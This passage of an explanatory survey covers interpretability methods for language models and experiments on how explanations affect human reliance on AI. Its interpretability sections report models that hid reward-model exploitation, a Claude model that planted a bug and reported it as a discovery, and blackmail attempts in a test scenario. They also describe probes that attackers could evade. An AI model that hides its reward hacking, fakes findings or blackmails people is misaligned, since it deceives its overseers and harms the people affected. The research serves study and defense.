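where y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it isn't. If the example prompt really was an attack, its loss is 0.20. If it was harmless, the loss is 1.70, and training will push its score down. The model itself doesn't change. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold for p above which the system acts. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no cost.

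Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used them to test whether a network's activations contained information about features such as grammatical category or sentence length. Barez and colleagues describe the result as a rich catalogue, but warn that researchers still need to consider what the presence of this information proves.

Suppose the triage assistant ran on a language model, and a probe could read the patient's sex from its activations with 95% accuracy. This wouldn't show that the assistant treats women differently. The network may carry the information for another purpose, such as writing "she" in a summary, and never use it to set the urgency level. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with sex in its training examples, such as pregnancy. A failed probe would be inconclusive too, because a network can store information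 in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

### Steering as a check on cause

To find out whether the model uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern and watch the output. If v is the pattern, scaled to length 1, they can add it or remove it:

adding: new x = x + α · v

removing: new x = x − (x · v) · v

With x = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the product x · v is 3, so removing the pattern leaves (0.6, −0.8). A probe along v now reads 0.

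The assistant was probably using the pattern for sex if removing it moved many patients from Level III to Level II and removing random patterns of similar strength did not. If removing it changed nothing, the model might still hold the same information in a second pattern. Adding a pattern at high strength, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, gives weaker evidence about normal behaviour.

For this question, an auditor could change the patient's sex in the record and compare the recommendations, which requires no access to the model's internals. Steering is more useful when the auditor can't edit the suspected cause in the input, such as the model's internal estimate of whether it is being tested.

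### Why most alarms can be false

If the thing a probe looks for is rare, most of its alarms can be wrong even when the probe is accurate. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A million conversations include 100 harmful ones, so the probe raises about 99 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

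c · r / (c · r + f · (1 − r)) = 99 / 10,098 ≈ 1%

where r is the share of conversations that are harmful, c is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it flags.

Catching every harmful conversation would add only one true alarm. To make half of the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be true, so the test would not reveal this problem.

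### Probes in a working product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are rare, and when the researchers chose the probes' thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a checker.

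| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
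| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses nearly all attacks in long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose an attacker hides a 50-token request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If each request token scores 8 and each code token scores −2, the average is −1.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the request still stands out.

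Looking for the highest score leads to more false alarms on long prompts, since a probe has more chances to find something suspicious. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in a long prompt, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked well but was 22 times as expensive.

A probe can pass difficult cases to a slower check. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars overlap. With the thresholds set another way, the combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth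 of the cost.

A second check can help a great deal with rare events. In the earlier example, suppose a language model reviews all 10,098 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 89 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. But the model may wrongly confirm more than 1%, because many of the probe's false alarms will be legitimate questions about security, such as how attackers broke into Equifax in 2017. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of such questions. At that rate, about 1,400 false alarms would remain, and only 6% of the remaining alarms would be real.

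The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. But the findings come from prepared test sets, some of them synthetic, and real attackers adapt. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks designed to get around them. Probes of this kind look most useful as a filter that takes little compute and makes casual misuse harder.

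### Translating activations into sentences

An investigator has to know what to look for before training a probe. A natural language autoencoder removes this requirement by describing activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from this text alone.

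If h is the original list of activations, z is the text that the verbaliser writes and R(z) is the rebuilt list, training lowers

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. For example, if guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the share explained is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

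This objective doesn't reward the text for being true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a hidden code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers therefore began by training both networks on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. To check for a hidden code after training, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

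The drawback of the first stage is that the descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. Their company, Anthropic, subtitled its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is more than the method can guarantee.

### What auditors found, and what the tool made up

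Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, descriptions of the model's internal state referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have settled on Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they confirmed the suspicion by finding prompts translated into English paired with untranslated replies.

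The researchers also ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One invented bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases.

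Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found this out without any access to the training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. When agents could search only the pre-training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well and gained nothing from the descriptions. The natural language autoencoder therefore seems most valuable to an auditor who can examine the model's activations but not its training data. Its usefulness also depends on the layer, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward models.

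The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that wasn't in the text. A substantial share of statements were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and checking anything important by another method.

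These errors were measurable because the input text was available for comparison. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a trick" in the same way. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may infer things that the activations don't contain.

Steering offers a partial check on these descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then completed the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts. In another experiment, a prompt asked for an odd number but its instructions showed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations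 did. This result is more convincing than the rhyme because the edit didn't name the new answer.

A natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes. This makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It is better suited to a few conversations that someone already has a reason to investigate, while a probe can run on every conversation.

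### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle answers a specific question about activations instead of writing a general description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to do this on about a million examples. The oracle receives activations from another copy of the model and a question, such as whether a text is positive or what words came before it. Researchers know the right answers for the training examples, so they can correct the oracle directly.

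One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined internals. For instructions that a model followed but kept secret, the figures were 59% and 52%. These results are impressive because the oracles had not been trained on activations from models with such secrets, but the oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times out of five.

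The oracles also don't indicate which answers are doubtful. Karvonen and colleagues note that they often guess when confidence is low, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. An answer may even come from the wording of the question, such as a yes when an investigator asks whether a model represents the user as Russian. The verbaliser is not given a question, so an unexpected mention of Russian in its output is better evidence.

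*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that when a logic puzzle lacked an essential fact, an oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. The oracle did better at explaining why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but mostly by repeating nearby keywords. On topics censored in Chinese models, its answers came mostly from its own knowledge. These problems look fixable, according to the paper. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changing the training data led to "modest but significant" reductions in invented and vague answers. Until oracles improve further, an investigator should also ask each question without the activations, to see how much of the answer comes from the oracle itself.

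### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much simpler and doesn't involve a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, and average this over a thousand prompts:

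J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J is a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, not only its effect in one prompt.

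Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public page for trying the method on open models, gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any steps. To do this, it has to identify the animal as a spider, and the lens is meant to make such intermediate ideas visible.

Researchers can check the lens by swapping one word's pattern for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" pattern for the "Rugby" pattern, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

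In audits, the readouts sometimes pointed to deception before the model's text did. After failing to find a bug in some code, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. In a blackmail test, the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. It still declined in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

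A list of words shows which ideas are present but not how they are connected. "User", "lie" and "tool" could mean that the user lied about a tool or that a tool lied to the user. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to an older method, the logit lens, and says it is unlikely to reveal much about how the model computes these ideas. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, so the lens may not work on every model. A clear advantage is that the lens can run while a model writes its answer. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, found that monitoring with a small set of words adds almost no computation.

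### What a clean readout means

A worrying idea can influence a model without appearing in any of these readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for a continuation in the past tense. The model continued it correctly, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the readout for the same passage. The model used the information both times, but the lens detected it only when the model had to name it.

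The lens reads only a small part of the activations, accounting for 6–7% of the variation for a typical concept. That part matters most for what the model can report. When the researchers repeated the swaps using only that part, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. But a model can do routine work without that part, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also run without it. The lens also has no single entry for an idea like "prompt injection", which takes more than one token to write.

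The other tools also have gaps. A probe detects only the property labeled in its training data. A natural language autoencoder may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for misbehavior if the model has no words for it. Sampling can also miss evidence. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each of many long responses. They usually missed the relevant passage, so they found awareness of the test less often than the models openly stated it.

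How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the tool would have found a problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and a tool reveals such aims half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still

(0.10 · 0.5) / (0.10 · 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

Researchers can estimate the detection rate for aims they have planted in a model, but nobody knows the rate for aims that arise by accident.

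### Who can use these tools

All of these tools need the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to customers. Developers can use the tools on any of their own models, and outside auditors can if the developer grants access. When a probe flags a user's prompt, the user may see only that the system refused to answer. Better probes can make these refusals less common, but they don't help the user predict them.

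Open models are an exception, because anyone with enough computing power can run them and record the activations. Neuronpedia's page and the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models make this easier. A hospital or bank that runs an open model on its own computers could train a probe on its own cases. It would need labelled examples of the failure it is trying to detect, staff who understand the method, and an estimate of how rare the failure is.

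Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at the bank Barclays, are trying to bring such methods into finance. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes what they believe is the first application of mechanistic interpretability in the industry. They argue that the opacity of language models is a particular problem for banks, which must meet strict standards of fairness and accountability. In October 2026, they discussed their method for monitoring AI in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast that Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) published on the trade site Risk.net. Their interest in internal evidence doesn't establish that it catches errors ordinary testing would miss. To find out, a bank would have to compare the two on the same cases.

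*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents an interface that shows internal readouts to people without technical training. Its users design a personal chatbot by writing its instructions, but have little idea how those instructions will affect its behaviour. They are a sensible first audience because they can still change the instructions. For example, someone who had written "always be supportive" might see a high reading for flattery and add that the bot should point out mistakes.

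An interface like this is useful if people who see the readout predict the chatbot's behaviour better than people who see only the instructions. A fair test should also include a group that sees a few sample conversations, since that is a simpler alternative. Hong and Roth's study showed that asking people whether they feel better informed isn't enough.

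## Whether explanations help people decide when to rely on AI

People who use an AI system often have to decide whether to accept its recommendations, and many systems show explanations to help them decide. In most experiments, explanations have led people to accept more of the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but a few experiments have found ways to make people more selective.

### Four kinds of explanation

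Suppose a bank's model estimates that an average applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, but gives only 20% to an applicant with a low income and a large debt. An explanation by feature attribution divides this difference of 40 points between the applicant's features. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. With two features, the share of income is

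φ(income) = ½ · [v(income) − v(nothing)] + ½ · [v(income, debt) − v(debt)]

Here v is the model's estimate when it is given only the features in brackets. If the estimate is 60% with no features, 40% with income alone, 50% with debt alone and 20% with both, then income accounts for ½ · (−20) + ½ · (−30) = −25 points. The same calculation gives −15 points for debt, and together they make up the full drop of 40. With more features, the method averages over every order in which the features could be added. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's estimates for cases close to the applicant's. For a text, either method can highlight the words that mattered most.

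An explanation can also consist of similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with about the same income and debt, two of whom did not repay. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "the loan would have been granted if your debt had been $3,000 lower". Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, point out that the applicant may prefer a counterfactual because it suggests something to do, while a data scientist debugging the model may learn little from it. They also warn that explanations produced after the fact may not reflect how the model behaves, and that some methods give different explanations for nearly identical cases.

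Language models usually explain their answers by writing out reasons, sometimes with links to sources. These reasons may not reflect how the model produced the answer, but a reader who can check the argument can still learn whether it supports the answer, which helps them decide whether to accept it.

### How to measure reliance

Overreliance and underreliance are both conditional probabilities:

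overreliance = P(person accepts the advice | the advice is wrong)

underreliance = P(person rejects the advice | the advice is right)

An explanation can make people less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without an explanation, people accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. In this example, people who reject right advice always make a mistake, and people who reject wrong advice find the correct answer half the time.

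| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 15 |
| AI errors that people corrected | 5 | 2.5 |
| Correct decisions in total | 73 | 78.5 |

With this explanation, people became less selective and corrected half as many of the AI's errors. Reporting only the total would make the explanation look like a success, because the total rose. People would have done even better by accepting every answer without reading it, since the AI alone gets 80 right.

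The result also depends on the AI's accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, the explanation would lower the total number of right decisions if the AI were right in fewer than about 56% of cases. The two kinds of mistake also may not be equally serious. The explanation prevents 8 mistakes in which people reject right advice and adds 2.5 in which they accept wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it might when a triage assistant ranks a very sick patient too low, people are better off without the explanation.

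### What people do when they can see how a model works

Seeing how a model works can help the people who build it. Vaughan and Wallach describe a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One simple model consisted of readable rules, and the project's researchers noticed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. This was because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers could fix the fault because they had found the rule.

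*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this kind of openness also helps ordinary users. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its estimates. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same estimates for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

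Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is a test of understanding called simulatability. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed the model's estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overvalued. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and all prices cut to a tenth. For a less strange apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they departed from the model's estimate, so the finding rests largely on one extreme case.

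The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted participants from the apartment. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Warning users that a case is unusual may therefore help them more than showing them how the model works.

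### Explanations from an AI that is no better than its users

Before 2020, several studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. In such a study, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation.

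Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

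On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, reached 88%. So people and AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanation didn't improve accuracy further. The researchers found no significant benefit from explanations on the other two tasks either.

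On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead helped people overrule the AI's errors, perhaps because most people found those errors obvious.

The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer themselves. Participants liked explanations in which a person had picked the highlighted words. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

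### Whether the explanation makes checking easier

The leading account of these mixed results comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh up, perhaps without noticing, whether checking the AI is worth the trouble. In a simplified form, a person checks if

P(AI is wrong) · value of correcting the error > effort of checking

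If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort, but it is worth almost nothing if a correct answer earns 1 cent. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, using the explanation to check the AI's answer was nearly as much work as the task itself. For example, someone estimating a meal's calories from a photo gains little from a list of ingredients if they still have to estimate the calories in each one.

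The researchers tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them took so much work. When the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

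This is good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. Highlighted words in a beer review can't show whether the AI's verdict is right, because the sentence that changes the verdict may be one the AI didn't highlight. A person can only be sure by reading the whole review, which is the original task.

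Another weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that checking took too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly address this in their last study, which measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. As they had predicted, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and the explanations easier to follow. But effort can't explain everything, because people also have to notice that there is something to check. Participants in the apartment experiments missed the problem even though multiplying three bathrooms by $350,000 is easy.

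Similar past cases may be easier to use than highlighted features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which non-experts worked with an AI on data in a table or on short biographies. Only explanations that showed examples improved people's overall performance. With the table, people who saw highlighted features did worse than the comparison group. Examples may have helped more because people can judge whether two cases are alike without knowing how the model weighs its features.

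A system can also make people think by slowing them down, for instance with a checklist or a short wait before they can answer. Such measures are called cognitive forcing functions. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, with about 200 participants, in which these measures improved decisions more than explanations did when the AI was wrong. Participants disliked them, though, and those who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the measures made people accept less of the AI's correct advice.

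### Reasons and sources from a language model

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these arguments affect people and whether links to sources help. Each of 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers wrote these answers in advance with ChatGPT so they could control whether each answer was right and whether it came with reasons, three links, or both.

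The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show participants' accuracy in the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, and what their accuracy would be if Theta were right 90% of the time and they behaved the same way.

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if Theta were 90% right |
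| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Comparing the rows is more informative. Reasons raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more selective, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

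Whether reasons are worth adding to the sources depends on the AI's accuracy. In the experiment, people did slightly better with sources alone than with both. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would do better with both, because rejecting a right answer would then be the more common mistake. People would probably also learn to trust a more accurate AI more, which the last column doesn't account for.

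The sources helped even though only 119 of the 308 participants ever clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly only 37% of the time, but that was more than the 24% for people who had links and didn't click. Part of this difference may be because more careful people click more. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question.

These sources were also real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Readers who don't open the links may therefore trust an answer more than they should.

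Participants noticed some errors without opening anything. Three of the twelve wrong answers with reasons contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. Participants accepted the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and the other nine 83% of the time. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, the result fits the effort-based account, since a reader can find a contradiction without leaving the page. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

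People may check more when checking is their main task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues in which participants had to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Of the participants, 64% opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants also found explanations useful, especially when the AI was right or very certain, but they relied mainly on the evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question at home probably behaves more like Kim and colleagues' participants.

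### When reasons help, and when they crowd out what people know

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for written explanations, from an experiment with LSAT questions. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overreliance and underreliance both fell, which rarely happens in these experiments. Explanations by human experts helped less, raising the figures to 68.3% and 36.2%.

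An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment depended on facts, and someone who doesn't know the population of Brazil can't tell whether a paragraph states it correctly. This may be why reasons made people more selective on LSAT questions but not on factual ones. It doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on LSAT questions. Their explanations were at most two sentences long and came from experts, which may have given readers too little to check.

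Even with reasons, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, then at the rates in the experiment people would answer about 56 correctly without reasons and 81 with them, compared with 80 if they accepted every AI answer.

Many users are less able to check an AI's answer than someone with an LSAT question. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) argues that the realistic user knows enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer. If users have no way to check an answer, an explanation can't make checking it easier.

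Explanations can also cause problems for users who know things the AI doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had information about "personality fit" and were told explicitly that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version of the reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. The reasoning couldn't have taken personality fit into account, so it gave participants no good reason to set their own knowledge aside.

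An increase of four points is small. But a triage nurse is in the same position if she knows that a patient takes beta blockers and the assistant doesn't have that information. A clear explanation of how the pulse led to Level III might make her less likely to act on what she knows. A list of what the assistant did not consider could help her more.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

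g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / typical spread of the scores

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (average g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

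Their data also show that, on average, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one series of experiments, people alone classified bird images with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can probably tell when the AI is wrong, and so when to rely on it, but people often consult an AI because they aren't good at the task.

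In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of their work. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

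This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger improvements over people working alone, which seems to contradict the earlier analysis. This is only weak evidence that explanations help people decide when to rely on AI. The researchers call the finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The finding also relies on the measure that Bansal and colleagues warned about. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that makes people accept all its answers will also produce a larger improvement, just as the total rose from 73 to 78.5 in the example of 100 cases.

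### How many explanation methods anyone has tested on people

Most research on explanations doesn't include an experiment with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned a term such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the review.

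The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because the researchers didn't read the other 18,001 papers and their second search left out the common phrase "user study". That search would have missed the paper by Bansal and colleagues, judging by its abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. That is probably a better estimate for prominent work, but even so, researchers had not tested most methods on the people they were for.

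The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many used students to evaluate explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Others only compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, or asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. Their answers don't show whether anyone could use the explanation to catch an error.

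Not every method needs this kind of test. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses an explanation to discover how something works can check the discovery directly. But a developer who says that an explanation helps doctors needs to test that claim with doctors.

### Whether people can act on an explanation

Nearly all of these experiments let people use an explanation only to accept or reject the AI's answer. At work, people have more options. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The doctors imagined using an AI recommendation to choose a drug dose for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses.

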